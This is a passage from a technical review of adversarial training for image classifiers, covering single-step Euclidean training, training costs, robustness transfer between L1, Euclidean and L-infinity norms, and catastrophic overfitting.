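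Theory gives some idea of when plain FGM would be enough. Mehouachi and Jabari (2025), in *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio*, consider a loss that is convex throughout the ball, meaning that it never curves downwards. The worst perturbation δ* then lies on the surface of the ball and points along the gradient at the perturbed image itself:

δ* = ε·g(x + δ*) / ‖g(x + δ*)‖₂

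One can search for the worst perturbation, δ*, by taking a step of length ε from x along the gradient, then repeatedly stepping from x again using the gradient at the latest point. Plain FGM is the first round of this search. Mehouachi and Jabari show that it misses δ* by at most Kε, with K = 2ελ/‖g‖₂, where λ is the largest curvature in the ball and g is the gradient at x. The possible error as a share of the radius is therefore proportional to the radius and shrinks when the gradient is large. The random start moves δ about 0.58ε away from the plain step even when the loss is exactly linear, so when K is small, such as 0.2, the noise harms the attack more than the curvature does. The bound depends on the convexity assumption, for which their evidence is plots of the loss around some CIFAR-10 training images.

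### Fewer steps and more processors

Goodwin and colleagues trained ResNet-50, a 50-layer network with about 23 million weights, on two datasets. One was CIFAR-10, where they used a radius of 1.0. The other was Restricted ImageNet, a subset of ImageNet with 257,735 training photographs in broad groups such as dogs, turtles and insects. They cropped these images to 224 by 224 pixels and used a radius of 3.0.

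Every run was scheduled to last 150 epochs with batches of 256 images, and the learning rate fell tenfold every 50 epochs. The multi-step baseline was seven-step PGD with a random start and steps of size 2.5ε/7, or about 0.36ε. Goodwin and colleagues timed each method on two graphics processors (GPUs) and again on eight. The table gives the training time in hours for all 150 epochs.

| Dataset | Training method | 2 GPUs | 8 GPUs |
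|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Seven-step PGD | 9.1 | 3.0 |
| CIFAR-10 | One-step | 2.9 | 1.1 |
| CIFAR-10 | Ordinary | 1.2 | 0.7 |
| Restricted ImageNet | Seven-step PGD | 127.5 (estimated) | 38.8 |
| Restricted ImageNet | One-step | 39.8 | 12.9 |
| Restricted ImageNet | Ordinary | 17.7 | 8.4 |

The estimate is used because the run did not finish. On two GPUs, going from seven steps to one made training 3.1 times faster on CIFAR-10 and 3.2 times faster on Restricted ImageNet. Based on the number of passes, it should have been four times faster. Part of the shortfall is due to the first attack step, which added 1.7 hours to ordinary training on CIFAR-10, while each of the other six added about 1.0. Adversarial training seems to involve some work that does not depend on the number of steps.

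Going from two GPUs to eight made seven-step training faster by similar factors, 3.0 and 3.3, but it only divided the computation among more GPUs. Taking fewer steps reduces the total computation. On CIFAR-10, one-step training on two GPUs took 2.9 hours, or 5.8 GPU-hours, while seven-step training on eight GPUs took 3.0 hours, or 24 GPU-hours.

Adding GPUs also speeds up training less than proportionally. With eight GPUs, each handles 32 images of a batch instead of 128, and Goodwin and colleagues found diminishing returns when they timed PGD on progressively smaller batches. One-step training on CIFAR-10 used 8.8 GPU-hours on eight GPUs, 50% more than on two. The extra GPU time may be worthwhile for someone with idle hardware and a deadline. Combining both changes, from seven steps on two GPUs to one step on eight, cut training time about eightfold on CIFAR-10 and tenfold on Restricted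 ImageNet.

One-step training took about one and a half times as long as standard training when both used eight GPUs, and a little over twice as long when both used two. Goodwin and colleagues describe one-step training on eight GPUs as approximately as fast as standard training, but this is true only if the standard training runs on two.

They changed nothing else to save time. Wong and colleagues' other accelerations would presumably help here too, as Goodwin and colleagues expected.

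### Robustness at small and large radii

Goodwin and colleagues measured robustness by attacking the networks with 20-step Euclidean PGD and ten random restarts, over a range of radii. They plotted the results as curves and gave no percentages. The one-step networks had higher robust accuracy than the seven-step networks at small radii and lower at large ones. Both were far more robust than networks with ordinary training.

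This pattern would be expected if the one-step networks had trained at a slightly smaller radius, and the geometry suggests that they effectively did. On a linear loss, seven PGD steps of 0.36ε from a perpendicular start produce a perturbation whose cosine with the gradient is 0.98, compared with 0.83 for the single step. The one-step attack therefore raises the loss about 85% as much, as if the radius on CIFAR-10 were 0.85 instead of 1.0. If this is the main cause, a longer step or a slightly larger training radius would close part of the gap without extra passes. Goodwin and colleagues tried only a step of 1.5ε, so they did not test this. Real losses also curve, and seven steps can follow the curvature, which a single step cannot do.

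The robustness result is weak evidence of stable training because Goodwin and colleagues took each network from its best epoch. They measured robust accuracy every five epochs, and on two GPUs the one-step CIFAR-10 run reached its best epoch after 1.4 of its 2.9 hours, at about epoch 70. They did not report the network's robustness over the remaining 80 epochs. Andriushchenko and Flammarion showed under the L-infinity norm that plain FGSM networks can look fairly robust at their best epoch and then lose all their robustness.

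An early peak is not evidence of a collapse either. The seven-step CIFAR-10 runs peaked at roughly epoch 105 on two GPUs and epoch 65 on eight. Robust overfitting, the gradual decline in robust test accuracy that often occurs late in adversarial training, could alone explain peaks in the middle of a run. The multi-step robust accuracy of the one-step networks at epoch 150 is missing, though measuring it would have taken little extra computation.

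Choosing the best epoch also makes both methods look slightly more robust than they are. CIFAR-10 has 10,000 images outside the training set, and Goodwin and colleagues used all of them for validation, so they apparently chose the epoch and measured the final robustness on the same images.

The Restricted ImageNet baseline has a further problem. The seven-step run on eight GPUs reached its best epoch after only 2.6 of its 38.8 hours, at about epoch 10, long before the learning rate first fell. The one-step run on the same hardware needed 10.9 hours to reach its best epoch, so seven-step training was faster by this measure. The early peak looks more like a sign of trouble in that run than a real advantage, but Goodwin and colleagues do not explain it. For the robustness test, they used a seven-step network that Engstrom and colleagues had already published, so the results may also reflect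 other differences in how the two groups trained their networks. The CIFAR-10 comparison does not have this flaw and deserves more weight.

Measured robustness also depends on the strength of the attack. Goodwin and colleagues did not use AutoAttack, which was new in 2020, and PGD can overstate robustness when it takes too few steps. Lee and Chandrakasan (2020) show this in *Rethinking Empirical Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness Using First-Order Attack Methods*, using Euclidean attacks on CIFAR-10 at a radius of 0.5. They trained two networks non-adversarially, one with an increasingly strong penalty on large weights and one without the penalty. Against five PGD steps, the first network kept 7.11% accuracy and the second 0.12%. Against 100 steps, the first network's accuracy fell below 0.1%, so its apparent advantage came only from the short attack.

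Twenty steps with ten restarts is a much stronger test than five steps, but AutoAttack would probably have lowered the curves. For L-infinity networks with a radius of 8/255, Mehouachi and Jabari report that their own one-step method has 51.31% robust accuracy under 50-step PGD with ten restarts and 42.43% under AutoAttack. Another one-step method fell from 49.51% to 41.65%. Both methods lost eight or nine points, and their order did not change. If Euclidean networks behave in the same way, the ranking of one-step and seven-step training is more reliable than the absolute level of the curves. Where two curves lie close together, however, even a small difference in how far they drop could reverse their order.

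### Do the features stay recognisable?

Goodwin and colleagues also examined whether one-step training preserves the recognisable features that had drawn them to the Euclidean norm, using the Restricted ImageNet networks and three kinds of picture.

In the first test, the researchers adjusted an image to increase a single feature, as Engstrom and colleagues had done. The network with ordinary training produced something like noise, while the one-step network produced distinct patterns that were slightly less complex than those of the seven-step network.

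The second is an interpolation between two photographs. The algorithm searches for an image whose features match a weighted mixture of the two photographs' features. As the weights shifted from one photograph to the other, the images from the adversarially trained networks changed more smoothly than those from the ordinary network.

For the third, they perturbed a photograph towards another class, such as from turtle to crab or from fish to insect, with almost no limit on the size of the change. They mention settings such as 1,000 steps and a radius of 500, which imposes no limit because two images of this size can differ by a Euclidean length of at most 388. With the one-step network, the results looked like the target class, though perhaps a little less distinctly than with the seven-step network. The ordinary network produced images that looked almost the same as the original.

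These pictures show a clear difference between ordinary and one-step training. Goodwin and colleagues chose the examples at random and describe them as typical, but they relied on their own judgement, without a panel of viewers or a numerical score. The small difference between one step and seven is harder to interpret because the seven-step network was again the downloaded one.

### Earlier uses of a single Euclidean step

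Like Lyu and colleagues, other early users of a single Euclidean step mainly wanted better accuracy on clean data. *Virtual Adversarial Training* (Miyato, Maeda and colleagues, 2017) compared several kinds of perturbation on MNIST. The test error on clean digits was 1.11% without perturbations, 0.84% with random noise, 0.79% with L-infinity adversarial training and 0.71% with the Euclidean version. Their own method, virtual adversarial training, reached 0.64%.

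Virtual adversarial training also takes one Euclidean step, but it needs no labels. It looks for the perturbation r, of length at most ε, that most changes the network's class probabilities. Miyato and colleagues measured this change with the Kullback–Leibler divergence D(r), which is zero when the two sets of probabilities are identical and positive otherwise. D therefore has its minimum at r = 0, where its gradient is zero, so the gradient at the clean image gives no direction for an ordinary gradient step.

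The curvature provides one. For a small perturbation, D(r) ≈ ½rᵀHr, where H is the matrix of second derivatives of D at r = 0. This expression is largest when r points along the direction in which D curves most, the eigenvector of H with the largest eigenvalue. The method approximates it in three steps:

1. Draw a random direction d of length 1.
2. Compute the gradient of D at the tiny displacement 10⁻⁶·d. This is approximately 10⁻⁶·Hd.
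3. Rescale the result to length ε and use it as the perturbation.

Multiplying by H stretches each component of d in proportion to the curvature in that direction, so the result leans towards the most curved direction. More rounds would bring it closer to that direction, but they made no useful difference on CIFAR-10 with 4,000 labelled images, where the test error was 14.18% after one round, 14.19% after two and 14.25% after four. One reason may be that at most nine of H's 3,072 eigenvalues can differ from zero. To second order, D depends on r only through the changes in the network's ten class scores, and adding the same amount to all ten has no effect. Even one round therefore removes the components of d in all the directions where the eigenvalue is zero. Miyato and colleagues caution that one round may not be enough for every dataset and network.

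A training step with one round takes three backward passes: one for the ordinary loss, one to find the perturbation and one for the penalty on D. The random start serves a different purpose here than in Goodwin and colleagues' 2020 algorithm, where noise accounts for 31% of the squared length of δ. Here it is necessary because the gradient at the clean image is zero, and it is so small that almost none of it remains in the perturbation. Miyato and colleagues also tested resistance to perturbations, but they made those perturbations with the same kind of search as in training, so the results are not strong evidence of robustness to multi-step attacks.

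The same approach works on text, except that words are discrete and can't be changed slightly. In *Adversarial Training Methods for Semi-Supervised Text Classification*, Miyato, Dai and Goodfellow (2016) therefore perturbed the embeddings, the lists of numbers by which a network represents words. They took one Euclidean step for the whole sequence of embeddings in a text. They also had to put the embeddings on a fixed scale, since a network could otherwise make them so large that a perturbation of fixed length would hardly matter.

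On IMDB film reviews, the error rate was 7.39% with ordinary training and 6.21% with the adversarial step. Random noise on the same labelled reviews reduced it only to 7.20%. Miyato and colleagues explained that in many dimensions, as in the geometry above, an average noise vector is nearly perpendicular to the gradient. Virtual adversarial training, which could also use unlabelled reviews, reached 5.91%. The word embeddings also improved. After ordinary training, "bad" was among the ten nearest neighbours of "good", because the two words occur in similar sentences, but after adversarial training it was only the nineteenth nearest.

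Virtual adversarial training failed only on short snippets from the review site Rotten Tomatoes, where it raised the error from 17.9% to 19.1%. Miyato and colleagues suspected that the unlabelled texts had outweighed the few labelled ones, so that training favoured stable answers over correct ones. They did not present this work as a defence against attackers, because a perturbed embedding does not correspond to any actual word.

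### A cheaper multi-step attack

Since one-step training had failed as a defence, researchers who wanted Euclidean robustness tried to make multi-step attacks more efficient. *Decoupling Direction and Norm for Efficient Gradient-Based L2 Adversarial Attacks and Defenses* (Rony, Hafemann and colleagues, 2018) introduced DDN, an attack that searches for the smallest perturbation that changes the label, whereas PGD searches for the most harmful perturbation within a fixed radius.

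The leading attack of this kind, by Carlini and Wagner, minimises a weighted sum of the perturbation's size and a term that rewards misclassification. The right weight varies greatly from image to image, and finding it takes thousands of iterations. DDN has no such weight. Each iteration steps along the normalised gradient and then rescales the perturbation to a target length, which shrinks by 5% if the current image already fools the network and grows by 5% otherwise. The perturbation moves back and forth across the boundary between two classes while its direction improves.

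On 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, DDN with 100 iterations took 4.7 seconds and found perturbations with an average length of 0.150. The full Carlini–Wagner attack took 1,793 seconds and averaged 0.154. DDN was therefore fast enough to use in training, though it still needed a lot of computation. Rony and colleagues trained a wide residual network on clean CIFAR-10 images for 200 epochs and then on DDN examples for 30, with 100 iterations per batch and perturbations limited to a length of 1.0. With 101 passes per batch in the second phase, the two phases together amount to about 3,230 passes through the training set. Goodwin and colleagues' 150 epochs amount to 1,200 passes with seven attack steps and 300 with one.

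The resulting network classified 89.0% of clean images correctly, 67.6% at a Euclidean radius of 0.5 and 39.9% at 1.0, counting an attacked image as correct only if the network classified it correctly under all three attacks. The public network of Mądry and colleagues reached 87.3%, 56.1% and 24.4%. Rony and colleagues interpreted this as an improvement over PGD training, but Mądry and colleagues had trained that network against L-infinity perturbations. A fair comparison would have used a network trained with Euclidean PGD at the same radius. The result does show that a long attack can be computationally practical if it is confined to the last epochs of training. Goodwin and colleagues proposed a similar schedule as future work, with one-step training in the early epochs and multi-step training in the later ones.

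### A recent Euclidean run

Later research on single-step training has mostly stayed with the L-infinity norm, but Mehouachi and Jabari include a Euclidean run on CIFAR-10 with a wide residual network and a radius of 32/255, or about 0.125. Its robust accuracy at that radius remained stable during training, while L-infinity training at 8/255 collapsed. However, an L-infinity perturbation at 8/255 can have about fourteen times the Euclidean length of the perturbations in the Euclidean run. Goodwin and colleagues used a Euclidean radius of 1.0 on CIFAR-10, eight times as large, but reported robustness at only a single epoch. Neither experiment therefore establishes that single-step Euclidean training at a radius of 1.0 stays robust to the end.

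## Does robustness learned under one norm hold under the other?

Goodwin and colleagues trained and attacked their networks under the Euclidean norm, so their results don't show whether a network trained against L-infinity perturbations also resists Euclidean ones. If it did, nobody would need Euclidean training for security, however little computation it took with a single step. Most experiments on this question used multi-step training, so the errors of the one-step approximation don't affect their comparison of the norms.

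### The margin of a linear classifier

A linear classifier computes a score s = w·x + b and classifies the input by the sign of s. A perturbation of radius ε can change the score by at most ε‖w‖₁ under the L-infinity norm and ε‖w‖₂ under the Euclidean norm, by the same argument that gives the FGSM and FGM steps. The smallest perturbation that reaches the decision boundary therefore has size |s|/‖w‖₁ or |s|/‖w‖₂, respectively. If the perturbation is measured in the L1 norm, the divisor is the largest absolute weight.

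Suppose two classifiers with b = 0 receive the input (3, 2, 2, 2). One uses only the first value, and the other adds all four.

| Weights | Score | L-infinity distance | Euclidean distance | L1 distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0, 0, 0) | 3 | 3/1 = 3 | 3/1 = 3 | 3/1 = 3 |
| (1, 1, 1, 1) | 9 | 9/4 = 2.25 | 9/2 = 4.5 | 9/1 = 9 |

The first classifier is more robust under the L-infinity norm and the second under the Euclidean norm. Training against one norm can therefore lead a classifier to use features that make it less robust under the other.

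For a linear classifier with weights w, the Euclidean distance from an input to the decision boundary is ‖w‖₁/‖w‖₂ times the L-infinity distance. This ratio is 1 if a single coordinate has all the weight and √d if all d weights have the same magnitude. If a linear CIFAR-10 classifier only just resists L-infinity perturbations of 8/255, the smallest Euclidean perturbation that changes its prediction might thus have a length anywhere from 0.031 to 1.74. The usual Euclidean test radius of 0.5 lies in this range, so whether the classifier is robust at that radius depends on how the weight is distributed across coordinates.

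Tramèr and Boneh (2019), in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, proved that on some data there is a trade-off between robustness to L-infinity perturbations and robustness to L1 perturbations. In their example, the label is +1 or −1. One strong feature usually equals the label, and d weak features are mostly noise, shifted towards the label by a small amount η. An L-infinity perturbation of 2η makes all the weak features look like those of the other class, and an L1 perturbation of 2 flips the strong feature.

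Suppose an attacker shifts the weak features of an input from class +1 and flips the strong feature of an input from class −1. Both inputs now have a strong feature typical of +1 and weak features typical of −1, so no classifier can tell them apart. Any classifier's accuracies under the two attacks therefore add up to at most 100%, so their average is no better than guessing. Flipping the strong feature changes one coordinate by 2, which is also a Euclidean perturbation of 2. The same argument therefore rules out robustness to L-infinity perturbations of 2η and Euclidean perturbations of 2 at once. Real images are far more complicated, as Tramèr and Boneh acknowledge, so measurements are needed to show how serious the conflict is.

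### A false success on MNIST

The first measurements suggested that robustness carries over from the L-infinity norm to the Euclidean norm. Mądry and colleagues used Euclidean PGD to attack networks they had trained under the L-infinity norm. They reported that the MNIST network, trained at an L-infinity radius of 0.3, kept quite good accuracy even at a Euclidean radius of 4.5, and noted that perturbations of this size could confuse a person.

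Li, Chen and colleagues (2019) showed in *On Norm-Agnostic Robustness of Adversarial Training* that PGD had overstated the Euclidean robustness of a network trained under the L-infinity norm. They suspected that adversarial training had made the loss nearly flat around each image, leaving PGD without a useful gradient. Their attack averages the gradients at many randomly perturbed copies of the current image and takes a Euclidean step along the average. At a Euclidean radius of 4, the L-infinity network classified 92.8% of MNIST images correctly under PGD and 0.0% under the new attack. The accuracy of a network trained with Euclidean PGD fell only from 97.0% to 96.6%, so its measured robustness was not due to the same failure of PGD.

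Tramèr and Boneh found the same problem at a Euclidean radius of 2. A network trained under the infinity norm kept 78.1% accuracy under PGD but only 11.3% under a combination of attacks that included one that doesn't use gradients. Under the same combination, an ordinary network kept 8.5% and a network trained under the Euclidean norm kept 71.8%.

They traced the false robustness to the first layer of the network, where a few filters respond only to pixel values above about 0.3 or 0.7. Most MNIST pixels are black, with a value of 0, and an L-infinity perturbation of 0.3 cannot raise them above the lower threshold. A Euclidean perturbation of length 2 can raise 44 of them just above it. But these filters have a gradient of zero at a black pixel, so PGD has no signal for which pixels to raise. This is a case of gradient masking, in which adversarial examples exist but gradients no longer lead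 attacks to them.

### Measurements on photographs

Li and colleagues did not see a similar collapse on CIFAR-10, and later measurements on that dataset show partial transfer. Croce and Hein (2022), in *Adversarial Robustness against Multiple and Single l_p-Threat Models via Quick Fine-Tuning*, trained an 18-layer residual network with ten-step attacks in each of three norms. They tested it with the two strongest gradient attacks from AutoAttack. The table gives averages over three runs.

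| Training norm | Clean accuracy | L-infinity, 8/255 | Euclidean, 0.5 | L1, 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L-infinity | 84.0% | 48.1% | 59.7% | 6.3% |
| Euclidean | 88.9% | 27.3% | 68.7% | 25.3% |
| L1 | 85.9% | 22.1% | 64.9% | 59.5% |

Under Euclidean attack, the L-infinity network was 9 points less accurate than the network trained against that attack. Under L-infinity attack, the Euclidean network trailed the L-infinity network by 21 points. This asymmetry is unsurprising, since the L-infinity perturbations can be much longer at these radii. The L-infinity network had almost no robustness to L1 perturbations, which can change a few pixels drastically.

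On ImageNet, with radii of 4/255 for L-infinity and 2 for Euclidean, transfer varied much more. An L-infinity-trained ResNet-50 classified 17.7% of images correctly under Euclidean attack, compared with 40.5% for a Euclidean-trained ResNet-50. Some L-infinity-trained transformers did as well as the Euclidean-trained ResNet-50. One research group's L-infinity-trained ResNet-50 scored 15.6%, and its L-infinity-trained transformer scored 40.1%. The type of network therefore probably matters a great deal, though the group's two training recipes may also have differed.

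Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019), in *Transfer of Adversarial Robustness Between Perturbation Types*, judged Euclidean training more favourably. They trained ResNet-50 networks on 100 ImageNet classes, using L-infinity radii from 1/255 to 16/255 and Euclidean radii from about 1.2 to 18.8. The Euclidean networks were slightly less accurate than the L-infinity ones against L-infinity attacks, but more accurate against every other type, including L1 perturbations and elastic distortions.

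The choice of radii may explain why Euclidean training lost so little here but 21 points on CIFAR-10. Kang and colleagues paired each L-infinity radius with a Euclidean radius equal to 77% of the Euclidean length of the longest perturbation that the L-infinity radius allows. On CIFAR-10 the figure was 29%. The Euclidean ImageNet network that Croce and Hein tested was trained at a radius of 3, which is 49% of the longest perturbation allowed at 4/255, and it was about 5 points less accurate than its L-infinity counterpart under L-infinity attack. These experiments also differ in other ways, and Kang and colleagues' attacks had to make the network predict a randomly chosen wrong class, which is harder than making it predict any wrong class. Still, a network trained at a small Euclidean radius should not be expected to resist L-infinity perturbations much longer than that radius.

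A small test radius can also make transfer look better than it is. *Adversarially Robust Few-Shot Anomaly Detection with Vision Foundation Models* (2025) tested a defence mainly against L-infinity perturbations of 8/255, but also against Euclidean perturbations of 64/255. Performance under the Euclidean attack stayed close to clean performance, but the paper attributes this to a weaker attack and does not claim robustness specific to the Euclidean norm. On any image with more than 64 values, an L-infinity perturbation of 8/255 can have a Euclidean norm greater than 64/255.

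### What L1 and L-infinity robustness imply together

L-infinity robustness alone guarantees little under the Euclidean norm, but adding L1 robustness changes this. Croce and Hein (2019), in *Provable robustness against all adversarial l_p-perturbations for p ≥ 1*, worked out how much Euclidean robustness the two guarantee together. For a linear classifier that resists L1 perturbations up to ε₁ and L-infinity perturbations up to ε∞, the guaranteed Euclidean radius is

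ε₂ = ε₁ / √(ε₁/ε∞ − α + α²)

where α is the fractional part of ε₁/ε∞. The formula applies when neither of the two balls contains the other.

Their proof is geometric, but a shorter one uses the classifier's weights. If the classifier is scaled so that its score at x is 1, L1 robustness means that no weight exceeds 1/ε₁ in absolute value, and L-infinity robustness means that the absolute values of the weights sum to at most 1/ε∞. The Euclidean distance to the boundary is 1/‖w‖₂, so the worst case is the largest ‖w‖₂ that these limits allow. This occurs when as many coordinates as the sum permits have the maximum weight of 1/ε₁ and one more has the remainder. The number of maximum weights is ε₁/ε∞ − α and the remainder is α/ε₁, which gives the formula.

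For CIFAR-10, Croce and Hein used ε₁ = 12 and ε∞ = 8/255:

1. The ratio ε₁/ε∞ is 12 × 255/8 = 382.5, so α = 0.5.
2. The expression under the root is 382.5 − 0.5 + 0.25 = 382.25, and its square root is about 19.55.
3. The guaranteed radius is 12/19.55 ≈ 0.614.

The published value is 0.6178, apparently a slip, but the difference does not affect the argument. The formula √(ε₁ε∞) is a good approximation and also gives 0.614 here. This result exceeds the usual Euclidean radius of 0.5 and does not depend on the number of pixels.

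The guarantee is much weaker for a classifier whose decision boundary may curve in any way. It then rules out adversarial examples only within the two balls, and the shortest perturbation outside both has a Euclidean length of just 0.218. For a linear classifier, the guarantee also covers the convex hull of the two balls, which is the set of all weighted averages of a point from one and a point from the other. A flat boundary that avoids both balls also avoids their convex hull.

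Many neural networks are linear within small regions around each image. Croce and Hein trained small networks with a penalty that widens these regions and moves the decision boundary away from the image. On CIFAR-10, they certified 35.4% of 1,000 test images against all three norms, at radii of 2/255 for the infinity norm, 0.1 for the Euclidean norm and 2 for the 1-norm. None of the other training methods they compared exceeded 2%, but their network classified only 53.0% of clean images correctly.

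For larger networks, the only evidence is experimental. Croce and Hein varied the L1 and L-infinity training radii while keeping ε₁ε∞ constant. The networks' measured Euclidean robustness hardly changed, as the linear formula predicts, although the guarantee for curved classifiers ranged from 0.13 to 0.44.

Tramèr and Boneh had tested the linear assumption more directly by attacking with mixtures of L1 and L-infinity perturbations. These mixtures make up the convex hull of the two perturbation sets, so against a linear classifier they should be no stronger than the better of the two separate attacks. On CIFAR-10, a network trained against both norms had 61.1% accuracy when the attacker could choose either norm for each image, and 58.0% when it could mix them. The linear account is therefore a good approximation here.

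### Training on the worst of three norms

The obvious way to train a network to resist attacks in several norms is to run an attack in each and train on whichever perturbation raises the loss most. Croce and Hein recorded which attack that was while a CIFAR-10 network trained this way, with radii of 8/255 for L-infinity, 0.5 for the Euclidean norm and 12 for L1. It was most often the L-infinity attack, a quarter to a third as often the L1 attack, and almost never the Euclidean attack.

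The linear estimate of the loss explains this. For an input gradient g, the L-infinity attack raises the estimate by ε∞‖g‖₁, and the L1 attack raises it by ε₁ times the largest entry of g. By the theorem, the larger of these two increases is at least 0.614‖g‖₂. The Euclidean attack raises the estimate by 0.5‖g‖₂, so at least one of the other two attacks is always stronger on a linear loss.

They therefore dropped the Euclidean attack. Their method, extreme norms adversarial training (E-AT), uses either an L1 or an L-infinity attack for each batch, more often choosing the norm under which the network currently makes more errors. In the table, the last accuracy column counts an image only if the network resists the attacks under all three norms.

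| Training method | Euclidean, 0.5 | All three norms | Seconds per epoch |
|---|---|---|---|
| L-infinity only | 59.7% | 6.3% | 151 |
| Euclidean only | 68.7% | 20.9% | 153 |
| Worst of three | 66.0% | 44.0% | 466 |
| E-AT | 66.4% | 42.4% | 160 |

The E-AT network came within about 2 points of the Euclidean-trained network's robustness without training on Euclidean perturbations. Each epoch of E-AT took a third as long as an epoch of training on the worst of three perturbations.

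Whether this result makes Euclidean training redundant depends on the radii. On MNIST, with radii of 0.3 and 10, the formula gives about 1.74, below the Euclidean test radius of 2. At that test radius, E-AT reached 56.4% robustness, compared with 70.7% for Euclidean training. Goodwin and colleagues' CIFAR-10 radius of 1.0 is also well above 0.614.

*S2O* (2026) includes two settings of this harder kind. It adds a regulariser based on statistics of the network's weights to an existing method for several norms, and reports state-of-the-art accuracy on CIFAR-10 against all three norms (L-infinity, Euclidean and L1). The respective radii are 2/255, 0.5 and 12 in one setting and 8/255, 1.5 and 12 in the other. The formula gives Euclidean radii of only 0.307 and 0.614, so in both settings the Euclidean attack can find perturbations that the other two norms do not cover.

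### Converting a network by fine-tuning

A network that is robust under one norm is also a good starting point for training under another. Croce and Hein trained published CIFAR-10 networks for three more epochs with ten-step attacks in a new norm. The results below are for a very large residual network whose original training included extra images.

| Original norm | Fine-tuning norm | L-infinity, 8/255 | Euclidean, 0.5 | L1, 12 |
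|---|---|---|---|---|
| L-infinity | None | 65.6% | 66.9% | 8.1% |
| L-infinity | Euclidean | 47.4% | 80.0% | 34.0% |
| L-infinity | L1 | 33.9% | 74.7% | 70.2% |
| L-infinity | L1 and L-infinity (E-AT) | 54.3% | 78.2% | 58.3% |
| Euclidean | None | 43.1% | 81.7% | 34.6% |
| Euclidean | L-infinity | 58.5% | 73.5% | 11.4% |

Three epochs of Euclidean fine-tuning brought the L-infinity network's Euclidean robustness within 2 points of that of a network trained under the Euclidean norm throughout. Clean accuracy rose from 90.7% to 92.8%, but L-infinity robustness fell by 18 points, so fine-tuning largely traded L-infinity robustness for Euclidean robustness. Fine-tuning with E-AT lost less L-infinity robustness and raised accuracy against all three norms from 8.1% to 51.2%.

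The trade-off was smaller on ImageNet, where one epoch of fine-tuning was enough. Euclidean fine-tuning raised the L-infinity ResNet-50's accuracy under Euclidean attack from 17.7% to 41.5% and lowered its accuracy under L-infinity attack from 29.8% to 25.5%. L-infinity fine-tuning raised the Euclidean ResNet-50's accuracy under L-infinity attack from 25.0% to 31.5%, while its accuracy under Euclidean attack fell only from 40.5% to 40.1%.

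This shortcut needs a network that is already robust. After three epochs of E-AT, an ordinary 18-layer network had 29.8% accuracy against all three norms, and its clean accuracy had fallen from 94.4% to 66.6%. The same network, when already robust under the L-infinity norm, reached 42.2% accuracy against all three norms and 82.7% clean accuracy.

Fine-tuning can also reduce the robustness a network already has. *Adapting to Evolving Adversaries with Regularized Continual Robust Training* (2025) fine-tuned Euclidean-robust networks against an attack that shifts pixels. This lowered the loss on clean images but raised the loss under the worse of the two attacks. Both losses fell when training also penalised changes in the network's output under perturbation.

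The training time looks short if a robust network is already available. For the 18-layer network, three epochs of E-AT took about 8 minutes, compared with roughly three and a half hours for the full 80 epochs. For the very large network, three epochs took over eight hours.

No published timing compares this with one-step Euclidean training, but the forward-backward passes can be counted. Three epochs with ten attack steps take 33 passes through the training set, about the same as 16 epochs of one-step training. Goodwin and colleagues' one-step training took 300 passes, about nine times as many. If the L-infinity network must first be trained for 80 epochs with ten steps, however, the total rises to 913 passes, about three times as many as one-step Euclidean training from scratch. Starting from a single-step L-infinity network might combine both reductions, but the networks that Croce and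 Hein converted were not trained that way.

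## Catastrophic overfitting: what happens inside the network

During single-step training, a network can become more robust for many epochs and then lose nearly all its robustness within a single epoch. Wong and colleagues named this failure catastrophic overfitting. The network's accuracy under multi-step attacks falls to about zero, while it remains accurate under the one-step attack it trains on.

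"Overfitting" usually means that a model performs better on its training data than on new data, but in catastrophic overfitting, PGD accuracy falls to zero on the training images too. *Understanding Catastrophic Overfitting in Adversarial Training* (2021) therefore describes the failure as overfitting to a weak attack. In its example, FGSM accuracy jumped on both training and test images. Training with a one-step version of DeepFool failed in the same way, so the problem is not limited to FGSM.

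In a typical case, Andriushchenko and Flammarion trained an 18-layer residual network on CIFAR-10 with plain FGSM at 8/255. Its test results changed within a single epoch, around epoch 23 of 30.

| Measurement | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy under PGD | 40.1% | 0.0% |
| Accuracy under FGSM | 43.5% | 86.7% |
| Gradient alignment | 0.95 | 0.05 |

Gradient alignment is the cosine between the input gradient at an image and the input gradient at a random point in the L-infinity cube around it. A value of 1 means the two gradients point in the same direction, as they do when the loss is linear. At 0.05 they are almost perpendicular, so the gradient at the image does not predict how the loss changes a short distance away. The FGSM and PGD perturbations also became nearly perpendicular to each other. Before the collapse, the average loss under PGD had never exceeded the loss under FGSM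 by more than 5%, so a single step had raised the loss almost as much as many steps.

Robust overfitting looks quite different from catastrophic overfitting. When Andriushchenko and Flammarion added a penalty that keeps gradients aligned, the network did not collapse even in 200 epochs, but training beyond 30 epochs still slightly reduced its robustness on test images. *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (Wei, Guo and Wang, 2025) compares the two failures by scoring how much a network relies on features that several classes share, such as the wheels of cars and trucks. In multi-step training at 8/255, the score fell from 25.6 at the most robust epoch to 9.0 at the end, and robust accuracy fell from 47.8% to 42.5%. In single-step training, the score was only 2.1 after the collapse. These results are correlations, and the loss of shared features may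 well be a result of the collapse.

### The radii at which training collapses

Robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 collapses just above the limits mentioned earlier, 6/255 for plain FGSM and 9/255 for random-start FGSM. At 10/255, random-start FGSM ends with 0% robust accuracy unless training stops early. Andriushchenko and Flammarion found that free training and two-step PGD training also collapse, but at larger radii than plain FGSM.

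These limits depend on the dataset and the training schedule. On SVHN, a set of house-number photos, the methods performed about equally well only up to 4/255. On ImageNet at 6/255, random-start FGSM collapsed after three epochs but plain FGSM did not, the reverse of what usually happens. Andriushchenko and Flammarion lacked the resources to repeat the ImageNet runs with different random seeds, so chance may explain that result.

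### A weak attack that training makes weaker

Most explanations of the collapse involve a feedback loop between the network and the attack:

1. As the network learns, its loss becomes more curved around the training images.
2. The gradient at the starting point becomes a worse guide to the loss at the end of the step, so FGSM finds less harmful perturbations.
3. The weight update lowers the loss at those perturbations and leaves more harmful ones nearby uncorrected.
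4. Curvature can then grow further, which weakens FGSM again.

Curvature in the loss can hide a serious weakness from single-step training. Let k run from 0 at the clean image to 1 at the full FGSM step, and suppose the loss rises by ak − bk². At the full step the rise is a − b. If b equals a, the loss there is the same as at the clean image, but halfway along it is higher by a/4. When the loss is linear, b is zero and single-step training directly penalises the slope a. With curvature, a can grow without limit and leave the loss at the full step unchanged, as long as b grows by the same amount.

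Multi-step training interrupts the loop at step 2 because PGD computes a new gradient partway along and can therefore find the high loss in the middle. The weight update then reduces that loss.

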